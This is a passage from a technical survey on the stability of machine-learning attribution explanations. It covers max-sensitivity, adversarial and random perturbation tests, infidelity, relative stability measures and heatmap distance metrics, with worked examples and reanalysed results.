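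Smooth activation functions remove the jumps. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(v)), is a rounded version of the ReLU, and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1/4. For a single softplus unit with weight vector w, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖w‖²/4. If w has length 2, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.1.

A sharper softplus, log(1 + exp(βv))/β, approaches the ReLU as β grows, and the limit on the Lipschitz constant rises to β‖w‖²/4. For β = 100, the same calculation gives a bound of 10 on the change, which is no longer useful because the unit's gradient always lies between zero and w and so cannot change by more than 2.

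### A search for unstable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps based on input gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the classifier's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the output falls.

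They could not compute gradients through most of these methods, so they searched for the largest ratio with Bayesian optimisation. This technique fits a statistical model to the ratios measured so far and uses it to choose the next point to test. Each trial requires a new explanation, so they allowed 200 trials per input, and only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. They limited perturbations to 0.1 per feature.

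On an artificial data set with two features, explanations from LIME and SHAP were fairly stable for a linear support vector machine. For a small neural network, they varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs, and the two methods often disagreed.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on standard tabular data sets. In the Boston housing data, they found two almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with categorical features, they explained a logistic regression model and compared each test example only with other examples, about 600 in all.

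The image experiments covered all seven methods. The first experiment added random Gaussian noise to one handwritten digit from MNIST, without searching for a bad perturbation. The network's probability for the predicted digit barely changed in three noisy copies, but the explanations varied considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion. A search around 100 test digits then found that small perturbations significantly affected every method. LIME was the most sensitive, which the paper attributes to LIME's use of "superpixels", patches of similar pixels that receive a single score.

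ImageNet photographs were too large for statistics over a whole test set, so the search was run around only a few of them. In the example shown, the network gives the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for the perturbed one. A person can hardly tell the two images apart, yet their saliency maps are markedly different. One example cannot establish how common such cases are, but it does show that a gradient explanation can change greatly while the probability it explains barely changes.

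They found that LIME and SHAP were less stable overall than the gradient-based methods. The randomness in LIME's masking might explain some of this, since two runs on the same input can give different scores unless the tester fixes the random numbers. If repeated runs differ by 0.05 and the search tries a point at distance 0.001, the ratio is 50 even if the input change had no effect. The methods' different scales may also have contributed, because the ratio uses the raw scores. The smaller search budget cannot explain the result, since fewer trials would tend to make a method look more stable.

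Bhatt and colleagues ranked the methods differently. They cite Ghorbani and colleagues for the opposite finding, that methods perturbing the input, such as SHAP, are less sensitive than gradient-based ones. In their own experiments, they explained neural networks trained on Adult (census records), Iris (flower measurements) and MIMIC (intensive-care records). They rescaled the explanations and compared each test point with nearby training points. The table gives the max sensitivity, then the average sensitivity, for three of the six methods.

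| Method | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.310 / 0.287 | 0.006 / 0.005 |
| Input gradients | 0.060 / 0.050 | 0.068 / 0.066 | 0.028 / 0.028 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.019 / 0.017 | 0.495 / 0.462 | 0.019 / 0.015 |

Each of these methods has the lowest max sensitivity on one data set. Integrated Gradients is the most stable of the three on Adult and the least stable on Iris. A ranking from one data set is therefore weak evidence of how stable a method is in general.

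### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

An attacker wants to change the explanation while the prediction stays the same, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' pairs of images.

The attacker can adapt PGD to this task by replacing the loss with the distance D between the explanations and rejecting any perturbation that changes the label. The search has to start from a random perturbation, because D is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0.

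Searching for the largest change in an explanation based on input gradients requires second derivatives of the network. In a ReLU network these are zero inside every linear region, so they don't show where the gradient will jump. An attacker can avoid this problem by replacing each ReLU with a softplus during the search and then checking the result on the original network.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) demonstrates a more controlled attack, in which a barely perceptible perturbation makes the explanation resemble any map the attacker chooses. All the class probabilities stay approximately the same, so the attack meets even the strict condition on the prediction. An attacker could use it to make an explanation highlight harmless features.

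The paper traces this weakness to curvature. The inputs for which a network gives the same output form a surface in the input space. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. An attacker who moves an input along the surface does not change the output, but if the surface curves, the gradient changes direction.

Moving along a flat surface does not turn the gradient, but if the surface bends like a circle of radius R, moving a distance s along it turns the gradient by s/R radians. For s = 0.1, the gradient turns by 11 degrees when R = 0.5 and by 115 degrees when R = 0.05, so in the second case it points partly backwards.

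*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* gives a bound with the same two factors. For gradient-based methods, the possible manipulation is at most proportional to how sharply the surface bends in its main directions (the principal curvatures) and to the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs (the geodesic distance).

A slight ripple in the output is enough to produce strong curvature. Consider the function

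f = x₁ + 0.001·sin(1000x₂).

The function's output never differs from x₁ by more than 0.001. Its gradient is (1, cos(1000x₂)). When x₂ rises from 0 to 0.0031, the output barely changes, but the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). According to the first explanation, raising x₂ would increase the output as fast as raising x₁ would, while according to the second it would reduce the output just as fast. Both explanations correctly describe the function's slope at their respective points.

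The usual training losses depend on the network's outputs at the training inputs, not on its slopes there, so they do not directly penalise a ripple like this. A network can therefore classify accurately and still have gradients that change direction quickly as the input changes.

High dimension also gives the attacker many directions in which to look for strong curvature. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Keeping the probabilities of 1,000 classes fixed imposes at most 999 independent conditions, because the probabilities sum to 1. For small perturbations, this leaves about 149,500 independent directions.

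Yeh and colleagues derive a related bound that doesn't require following the surface. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most H throughout the ball, its max-sensitivity is at most H·r. In the rippled function, H is 1,000, so a perturbation of 0.0031 can change the gradient by at most 3.1. The actual change is 2. Such bounds guarantee stability when the curvature is low. When it is high, they allow a large change but don't prove that one occurs. The attacks show that perturbations can often cause one.

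### Maxima over a few random samples

Most published values of max-sensitivity come from random sampling instead of an attack. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random perturbations around each input, with r = 0.1 in the max norm, and took the largest change they found in the explanation. They say the main attraction of max-sensitivity is that it can be estimated by sampling. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) used the same radius and number of samples when comparing 14 attribution methods.

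Recent work uses even fewer perturbations per input. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 20, and *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) used 10. The largest change in a random sample is only a lower bound on the largest change in the ball, and can be far below it.

How loose it is depends on how many directions the explanation is sensitive to. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, like those in CIFAR-10, and its explanation responds only to movement along one direction v. Let v have length 1 and entries of equal magnitude, and let the explanation change by |v·δ|. If each value can move by up to 0.1, the worst perturbation moves all of them in step with v and changes the explanation by 5.54. In a random perturbation, most of the contributions cancel. With uniform noise, the results are as follows:

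| Random perturbations tried | Typical largest change found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 |
| True maximum | 5.54 |

The largest change found in fifty samples is typically smaller than the true maximum by a factor of 39, and even with a million samples it is smaller by a factor of 19. For the same reason, random noise harms a classifier much less than an attack does.

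Sampling is much more accurate if the explanation is equally sensitive in every direction. If the explanation's change equals the Euclidean length of δ, almost every random perturbation changes it by about 3.2. The true maximum is still 5.54, so sampling underestimates it by less than a factor of two. A tester with only the random samples usually cannot tell which of the two situations applies.

The number of features also affects how far sampling underestimates the largest change. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which removes or replaces features one by one, on 32 tabular data sets with between 4 and 1,776 features. In the one-direction example, the largest change in 20 samples is below the true maximum by a factor of about 1.7 for 4 features and about 34 for 1,776. Pereira and colleagues describe max sensitivity as a measure of "worst-case instability" that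 is particularly relevant when the stakes are high, but a low score gives little assurance about the worst case on their data sets with many features.

Martino and Tschiatschek state that their score is a sampled approximation, not an exact worst-case bound. They used it to compare Integrated Gradients with FRInGe, their own variant of it, on 64 images for each of six networks. FRInGe had the lower median score on two networks and Integrated Gradients on the other four, so they don't claim that FRInGe is generally more stable.

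Their version also divides each change by the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which makes it resemble a local Lipschitz constant. But random perturbations of a large image all have nearly the same length. If each of 150,528 values moves by up to 0.02, the length is almost always close to 4.5. Dividing by it therefore mostly rescales the score, and the samples never come near the original image, where a jump in the gradient would produce the largest ratio.

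Testers use so few samples because each one requires a new explanation. Martino and Tschiatschek timed FRInGe at an average of 319 seconds per image on ResNet-152, the slowest of their networks. At that speed, explaining the original image and 10 perturbed ones would take 58 minutes, and with 50 perturbed ones it would take four and a half hours. Gevaert and colleagues also warn that the measure can take very long to compute for attribution methods that require a lot of computation.

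The sampled maximum reflects how often large changes occur more than how large the worst change is. If 1% of random perturbations cause a large change, 50 samples contain none of these perturbations 61% of the time, and 10 samples contain none 90% of the time. The expected score also rises with the number of samples, so values from 10 and 50 samples are not comparable. A method whose explanation changes moderately everywhere can score worse than one whose explanation is usually steady but changes greatly in a small region, even though the first method's true maximum is smaller.

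Taking the maximum over data points has a similar weakness. If only one training point lies within the radius, the maximum and the average are equal. Bhatt and colleagues report a max sensitivity of 0.060 for SHAP on Adult in the experiment in the table above, which uses a radius of 2. Another experiment in the same paper, with a radius of 1, gives 0.68. For the same input and data points, a smaller radius cannot raise the maximum, so something other than the radius must account for the difference.

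A high sampled score is still informative, because it comes from an actual perturbation that changed the explanation. With 50 samples, Yeh and colleagues found an average score of 1.15 for gradients multiplied by the image on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the explanations before and after perturbation. A more thorough search could only raise that score. A low score may mean that the explanation is stable or that the sample missed the perturbations that would change it.

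To narrow the uncertainty, a tester can raise the lower bound on the largest change by searching harder, with PGD if the explanation is differentiable, or with Bayesian optimisation or a genetic algorithm if it is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a step in this direction with 200 trials, but that is too few to explore an image with thousands of pixels thoroughly. For a gradient explanation, a bound on the curvature gives an upper bound on the change. If only random noise matters, average sensitivity is the better measure, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it.

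## Whether explanations should be stable in the worst case

A high max-sensitivity counts against an explanation only if the explanation should have stayed roughly the same, and that depends largely on how people intend to use it.

### Applying an explanation to nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation can only be valid around an input if it stays roughly constant there. They have in mind someone who uses the simpler explanation in place of the model to predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise treats stability measures as tests of whether a heatmap remains valid for neighbouring inputs. Subhash and colleagues add that people often assume this validity when they apply the explanation of one input to others that look similar, and may make a wrong decision as a result.

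For gradients, the argument gives an explicit error bound. Suppose a user predicts that a perturbation δ, of Euclidean length at most r, will change the output by g·δ, where g is the gradient at x. Let M be the gradient's max-sensitivity within distance r of x, without rescaling. The gradient at every point between x and x + δ then differs from g by at most M, so the prediction is wrong by at most M·r. With M = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the error is at most 0.02.

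An unstable gradient can be a poor guide to how much the output will change. The function f = x₁ + 0.001·sin(1000x₂) has gradient (1, 1) at x₂ = 0, so a user would expect the output to rise by 0.1 when x₂ rises by 0.1, but it changes by less than 0.001.

Yeh and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. If an explanation's predictions change much more between two nearby inputs than the model's behaviour does, the predictions must be poor for at least one of those inputs. In the rippled function, when x₂ goes from 0 to 0.0031, the predicted effect of adding 0.1 to x₂ flips from 0.1 to −0.1. The true effects at these two points can differ by at most 0.004, because the ripple stays between −0.001 and 0.001, so one of the two predictions is wrong by at least 0.098.

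This is a good reason to object to an explanation that changes much faster than its model, but not to one that changes only as fast as its model does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not give an ideal value for the local Lipschitz constant, because a reasonable value depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Attackers, audits and unknown noise

The worst case also matters if someone can gain from a misleading explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) consider a company that wants to use a biased classifier for bail or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can query the classifier and compute explanations, and are unlikely to approve it if they detect the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) seeks a defence in the same scenario.

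The company exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP query the classifier on artificially altered copies of a record. Slack and colleagues found that these copies look quite different from real records, and trained a random forest to tell the two apart. The combined classifier uses the random forest to send real records to a classifier that decides purely on race or gender, and altered copies to a harmless one that uses, for example, a made-up feature unrelated to race. It therefore discriminates against real people, while the explanations mostly reflect the harmless classifier. Slack and colleagues report that this worked against both LIME and SHAP on criminal-justice, crime and credit data.

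However, the company changed the model, not the input, so a low max-sensitivity offers no protection. If the explanations at x and x + δ both describe the harmless classifier, they will agree and both be wrong. The example shows that people have a motive to manipulate explanations, but stability under input perturbations protects against a different attack.

That attack requires someone who controls the input and cares about the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give an example from Ghorbani and colleagues in which an altered medical image keeps its predicted label but the explanation no longer points to the tumour. A company that selects the test cases for its own audit might also be able to alter them. A loan applicant controls some of the input but usually wants a different decision, not a different explanation. Where such an attacker exists, the maximum is the right measure for the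 same reason as with classifiers.

Even without an attacker, measuring the maximum change in an explanation has the advantage of requiring no assumption about how likely each perturbation is. But the tester has to choose a norm, a radius and a distance between explanations. Most published maxima also come from random samples, so they depend on the sampling distribution the tester chose. Only a proven bound, or a search thorough enough to find the maximum, avoids this dependence.

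Subhash and colleagues raise another problem. If an explanation varies smoothly except at a few isolated points, those points determine the maximum, even if a radiologist with a slightly noisy scanner will probably never encounter them.

### The constant explanation

An explanation method that gives every input the same scores has a max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that this useless explanation gets the best possible score on their measure. Its local Lipschitz constant and average sensitivity are also zero, so replacing the maximum with an average does not help.

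Unlike max-sensitivity, a classifier's worst-case loss can't be made low by stability alone, because it depends on the true label. A classifier that always answers "frog" is perfectly stable but gets only 10% of CIFAR-10 images right, with or without an attacker. Max-sensitivity corresponds to the consistency term in TRADES without the term that rewards correct predictions.

Yeh and colleagues supply the missing term with a measure they call infidelity. Let I be a random perturbation, often a large one that blacks out part of an image. The explanation φ(x) predicts that removing I lowers the output by I·φ(x), and infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

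infidelity = E[(I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The function f = x₁x₂ equals 1 at the input (1, 1). Suppose a random perturbation I sets the first feature, the second feature or both to zero with equal probability. The output falls to 0 in each case.

| Explanation | Predicted fall, one feature removed | Predicted fall, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both features | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
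| Gradient (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Lowest possible (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.11 |

No pair of scores predicts every case correctly, because the features interact. The constant explanation with zero scores does worst, as it should. But the ranking depends on which perturbations are likely. If I only removed one feature at a time, the gradient would have an infidelity of zero and Integrated Gradients would have 0.25.

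Infidelity is an average under a chosen distribution. Someone who prefers max-sensitivity because it requires no distribution will still have to choose one to rule out constant explanations. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising stability subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

### Lowering sensitivity and infidelity together

Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, although one might expect a trade-off between the two. Their method averages the explanations at nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does for gradients.

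The max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is provably at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the nearby inputs used for smoothing. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of rare jumps in the explanation. If 5% of the nearby inputs have a max-sensitivity of 1.41 and the rest have zero, the smoothed explanation has a max-sensitivity of at most about 0.07.

Their theorem on infidelity is

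infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanation nearby.

C₁ is small if the model's response to I varies little across nearby inputs, relative to the explanations' errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors of nearby explanations cancel when averaged.

The theorem as stated covers values of C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5, the right-hand side is negative whenever C₂ and the average infidelity are positive, but infidelity cannot be negative. The proof divides by 1 − 2√C₁, which is valid only if that quantity is positive.

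Applying the triangle inequality to the root mean squared errors fixes the mistake. The corrected bound is the same except that its denominator is (1 − √C₁)², and it holds for every C₁ below 1. It guarantees a reduction relative to the nearby average if C₂ is below (1 − √C₁)², which is 0.64 at C₁ = 0.04 and about 0.086 at C₁ = 0.5. Smoothing is therefore a safe choice if the model is much steadier than its explanations and the explanations' errors largely cancel. In other cases, the theorem does not establish whether smoothing helps.

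Yeh and colleagues also measured the effect of smoothing. The table gives averages over 50 images before and after smoothing. The infidelity figures for MNIST are based on a different kind of perturbation from the others, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Data set | Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
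| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × image | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient × image | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

On MNIST, smoothing reduces both sensitivity and infidelity by more than half. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's sensitivity does not change, although Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and data set. On ImageNet, sensitivity halves while infidelity barely changes. Smoothing made neither measure worse in these results, which supports the claim that stability and fidelity need not conflict, but both measures improved greatly only on MNIST.

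Sampling noise might explain the gradient result on CIFAR-10. Yeh and colleagues averaged the gradients over 200 noisy copies of each image and then rescaled each explanation to length 1. If the gradients of the copies mostly cancel, much of what remains is random, and rescaling magnifies that noise.

Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. Someone who chose the radius by sensitivity alone would keep increasing it and end up with a nearly constant explanation. Conversely, on ImageNet, the explanation they designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity of all those they tested (0.04) but also the highest sensitivity (1.33).

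The experiments measure infidelity for large perturbations, such as removing a whole square of pixels, whereas gradients describe the effect of tiny changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity as the change to a single feature shrinks to zero, so smoothing cannot reduce infidelity in that limit. Their results therefore show that smoothing helps a gradient explain large changes, which the gradient does badly on its own.

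### Models whose reasons change

Suppose a lender's classifier judges applicants under 25 by their savings and everyone else by their income. It approves two applicants who are alike except that one is just under 25 and the other just over. Correct explanations cite savings for the first and income for the second, so a stability test would penalise them. Subhash and colleagues warn that limiting the local Lipschitz constant makes explanations insensitive to all small perturbations, including those that change the model's prediction.

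Sometimes which inputs affect a model's output depends on how much they change. Yeh and colleagues' function of a and b has gradient (1, 0) at the point (20, 11.9), where the output is 16. If b rises by 0.05, the output stays at 16, as the gradient predicts. If b rises by 4, the output rises to 18, which the gradient does not predict. Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5). These scores correctly predict a rise of 2 for the large change but wrongly predict a rise of 0.025 for the small one.

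The raw gradient is therefore faithful for small changes to the input, and the smoothed gradient for large ones. In this example, stability and faithfulness conflict only if the explanation has to describe changes smaller than the radius over which it must be stable. The lender's classifier is different because the reasons for its decisions change at the age limit on any scale.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters for some images but not for others. A developer debugging this classifier needs to trace each output back to everything that influenced it, so the explanation should include the background pixels, even if that makes it unstable.

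Someone else may want to use the model to learn about the phenomenon it models, for example which features of a leaf indicate a disease. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that the explanation should then include only what the model uses consistently around the input. Such an explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a model is in a position closer to the developer's. If the model relies on background noise, an explanation that leaves the noise out makes the model look more trustworthy than it is. Stability is therefore less desirable in an audit than the argument about misleading explanations suggests, unless a separate test confirms that the stable explanation is faithful.

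### Scaling by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation *should* vary where the model behaves differently. Their measures, called relative stability, divide the change in the explanation by a change in the model. One of them is

relative output stability = max over δ of ‖percentage change in the scores‖ / ‖change in the logits‖.

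The logits are the model's raw scores for the labels, before it converts them to probabilities. The maximum covers only perturbations that don't change the predicted label, and a small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

Suppose a perturbation changes an explanation from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). The scores change by −50% and +50%, so the vector of relative changes has length 0.71. Dividing this length by the change in the logits gives a ratio of 7.1 if the logits move by 0.1, and 0.35 if they move by 2. The ratio is scaled this way because a large change in the model's output justifies a large change in the explanation.

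Measuring the change in the output alone may not be enough. The lender's classifier could reach nearly the same logits for the two applicants in different ways, and the ratio would then be very high for a correct explanation. Agarwal and colleagues' relative representation stability instead divides by the percentage change in the network's hidden layers. If the network uses different units for the two age groups, this ratio can stay low even though the explanation changes. But hidden units can also change in ways that cancel out before the output, so a large internal change does not prove that the basis for the prediction has changed.

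A third version, relative input stability, divides by the percentage change in the input. If the hidden layer can change at most L times as fast as the input, then relative input stability is at most about L times relative representation stability. In Agarwal and colleagues' test on census data, the calculated limits were on average 233% above the measured values.

The study compared six attribution methods and a random control on neural networks and logistic regression models, using credit, criminal-justice and census data. It used 100 test records from each data set and 50 random perturbations of each record. No method was completely stable. On the neural networks, SmoothGrad did best when changes in the explanation were measured relative to changes in the hidden layers or the output, with an average advantage of 12.7%.

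Relative stability penalises changes in an explanation less when the model also changes quickly, but it does not require the explanation to follow the model. A constant explanation still gets the best possible score, zero, because the numerator is zero whatever the model does. Percentages also exaggerate changes in unimportant features. A rise in a feature's score from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change, compared with 80% for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. And a user who applies an unstable explanation to a neighbouring input can be misled even if the model's behaviour fully justifies the instability.

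The older definition remains in use alongside this one. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) summarises the relative measures but still describes stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs.

### Testing an explanation without a correct answer

Unlike a prediction, an explanation usually has no known correct value, so a stable method may just repeat a mistake.

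In some experiments, researchers know which part of the input a classifier uses because they built that in. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one classifier that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption, then asked 16 people to work out from an explanation which half the classifier had used. Each person did eight tasks, which gives 32 answers for each of four explanation methods.

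| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for low infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

With 32 answers per method, the gaps between 47%, 50% and 53% are one answer each. Random guessing would give 50%, so smoothing the gradient did not noticeably help participants. The optimised explanation clearly did, but it had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues optimised it for perturbations that remove one half of the image, and participants had to say which half mattered.

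Most real models have no built-in correct explanation to compare against. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid the need for one by using worst-case perturbations to test whether an explanation picks out the right features. They attack the classifier twice, once changing only the features that the explanation ranks highest and once changing only the rest. If the ranking is right, a small perturbation of the top features should be enough to change the prediction, while the other features should require a large one.

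This test is easy to work out for a linear classifier. Suppose the weights are (3, 4, 1) and the margin is 1. A perturbation to only the first two features must have length at least 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2 to change the label, while a perturbation to only the third must have length at least 1. An explanation that ranks the first two features highest therefore passes, and one that ranks the third feature highest fails because changing the label through that feature takes a perturbation five times as large.

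A constant explanation generally fails this test too, since it highlights the same features for every image. The test also avoids a bias in methods that "remove" features by setting them to black. Setting a black pixel to black changes nothing, so these methods favour bright pixels and can miss a dark-coloured dog.

Hsieh and colleagues estimate the smallest perturbations with PGD, which can only overestimate their size. If the attack on the remaining features misses a small perturbation, the explanation looks better than it is. The test also checks the ranking at a single input, so an explanation can pass and still change completely at a neighbouring input. It complements a stability measure because it can detect explanations that score well on max-sensitivity because they are stable, even though they are wrong.

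### The distance between two heatmaps

Whether an explanation counts as stable also depends on how the tester compares two sets of scores. Many studies of image explanations use top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top k after the perturbation. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this measure penalizes harmless shifts. If the top pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap drops to zero, although a person would see almost the same heatmap.

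Kamath and colleagues count a top pixel in one heatmap as preserved if the other heatmap has a top pixel within w rows and columns of it. They used Ghorbani and colleagues' method to attack Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The exact overlap was about 40%, but with a tolerance of one pixel (w = 1), more than 90% of the top pixels were preserved on one version of the measure, so most of the apparent damage consisted of very small shifts.

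The effect also appears without an attacker. When Kamath and colleagues added random perturbations to ImageNet photographs, the top-k overlap for Integrated Gradients on an ordinarily trained network was only 26%, or 71% with a tolerance of three pixels. They report that, by the usual measures, random noise can look as strong as established attacks on explanations. A low overlap after an attack therefore does not show that the attacker found an unusually bad perturbation, and researchers should always report the overlap under random noise alongside it.

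The more tolerant measure also has a weakness, because unrelated heatmaps can score well on it. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered at random over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a tolerance of three pixels puts a 7 × 7 window around each one, and together these windows cover about 62% of the image. Two unrelated heatmaps like this would score about 62%, compared with an exact overlap of 2%. Top pixels in real heatmaps tend to cluster, so their windows usually cover less. But Kamath and colleagues also propose a variant that spreads the chosen pixels out, which increases the coverage.

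They also attacked the tolerant measure directly by including it in the attack's objective. The new attack was weaker than the old one on both measures. An attack that optimises a measure should do at least as well on it as one that doesn't, so the search probably failed to find the best perturbations. The high scores are therefore only upper bounds on worst-case stability.

Kamath and colleagues surveyed people to find out whether top-k overlap or their own, more tolerant measure agrees better with human judgement, and counted 70% of the answers in favour of their own. But they counted an answer this way whether the person saw no difference between the two heatmaps, saw a difference but found that both fitted the image, or preferred the heatmap of the perturbed image. Only a preference for the original heatmap counted in favour of top-k overlap. Someone who could not tell which heatmap was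 better and picked one at random would have supported the tolerant measure half the time.

The acceptable shift in an explanation depends on the task. A three-pixel shift makes no difference to someone checking whether a classifier used the flower or the background, but it could matter in a scan where the lesion is only a few pixels wide. In a table of loan applications, neighbouring columns may be unrelated, so moving the highest score from income to the adjacent column for gender changes the explanation completely, even though the shift is as small as possible.

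## Measuring how often an explanation changes

Measuring how often an explanation changes requires a rule for what counts as a change. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the Pearson correlation between two heatmaps, which is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Two explanations are inconsistent if the correlation is below 0.4, consistent if it is above 0.6, and undecided for values in between. These thresholds come from a rule of thumb, and a user can choose stricter ones.

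The frequency of changed explanations around an input x is then

P[correlation between φ(x + δ) and φ(x) is below 0.4, and the predicted label stays the same],

where δ is drawn uniformly from the perturbation set. This is the counterpart of probabilistic robustness for explanations. Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst explanation in the same perturbation sets, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two criteria.

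### Changed explanations and unchanged ones

A changed explanation is a failure if the prediction stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also count the reverse case, in which a perturbation changes the predicted label but leaves the explanation consistent with the original. Someone checking heatmaps for mistakes would see nothing unusual, so an attacker could hide a misclassification this way.

An explanation can be correct even if it stays the same when the prediction becomes wrong. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, it may have used the same pixels of the animal's head for either label, and a correct heatmap would then look the same for both. An explanation can also be correct if it changes while the prediction stays the same, as with the lender whose reasons change at an age limit.

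Huang and colleagues estimate an extreme value and a probability for each failure. For the first failure, the extreme value is the lowest correlation among perturbations that keep the label, and for the second, it is the highest correlation among perturbations that change the label.

### A genetic search for the worst explanation

Gradient-based attacks do not work on every attribution method, because methods such as LIME and SHAP are not differentiable. Huang and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs and the finished explanations. To find a changed explanation, it works as follows:

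1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations of the image.
2. Compute the explanation for each perturbed image and give the image a fitness score, which is the discrepancy between its explanation and the original one. If the label has changed, put a minus sign in front of the score.
3. Choose pairs of parents at random, with fitter images more likely to be chosen.
4. Swap half of the pixels between the two parents to produce two children, and alter some of the children's pixels at random without leaving the perturbation set.
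5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 500 rounds.

The algorithm searches in two stages for a misclassified image whose explanation is unchanged, because perturbations that change the label are rare. It first favours images close to being misclassified. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, it favours those whose explanations most resemble the original explanation.

The search computes about 500,000 explanations per image. Huang and colleagues compared it with the same number of random perturbations, measuring the mean squared difference between the two heatmaps. The table gives the largest difference found for each image, averaged over 100 images from each data set. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

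| Data set | Genetic search | Random sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.549 | 0.271 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 72 |
| CelebA | 3.204 | 0.013 | 246 |

Squaring exaggerates these ratios. In ordinary distance, the genetic search found changes about 8.5 times as large as random sampling did on CIFAR-10, and the max-sensitivity estimates from the same two sets of perturbations differ by the same factor (328 against 38.5). The gap is still large even though random sampling used 10,000 times as many perturbations as the 50 that many studies use. The true gap may be larger, because the genetic search also gives only a lower bound on the largest change.

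The search is practical only for explanations that take little time to compute. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues needed 0.09 seconds to compute and compare 1,000 explanations with gradient × input, and 294 seconds with LIME. At these speeds, 500 rounds for a single image take about 45 seconds with gradient × input and 41 hours with LIME.

### Estimating the probability of a rare change

Huang and colleagues estimate the probabilities with subset simulation, which is essentially the multilevel splitting that Webb and colleagues used for classification errors. For changed explanations, each stage keeps the 10% of perturbations whose explanations differ most from the original. For unchanged explanations of wrong predictions, the early stages move towards misclassification and the later ones towards explanations similar to the original.

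On one MNIST image, the estimates from subset simulation closely matched those from plain sampling with 100 million perturbations. Changed explanations on MNIST had a probability of about 5 in a million. Huang and colleagues calculated that subset simulation needed 15,000 samples to estimate this probability, while plain sampling needed 11.3 million for the same precision.

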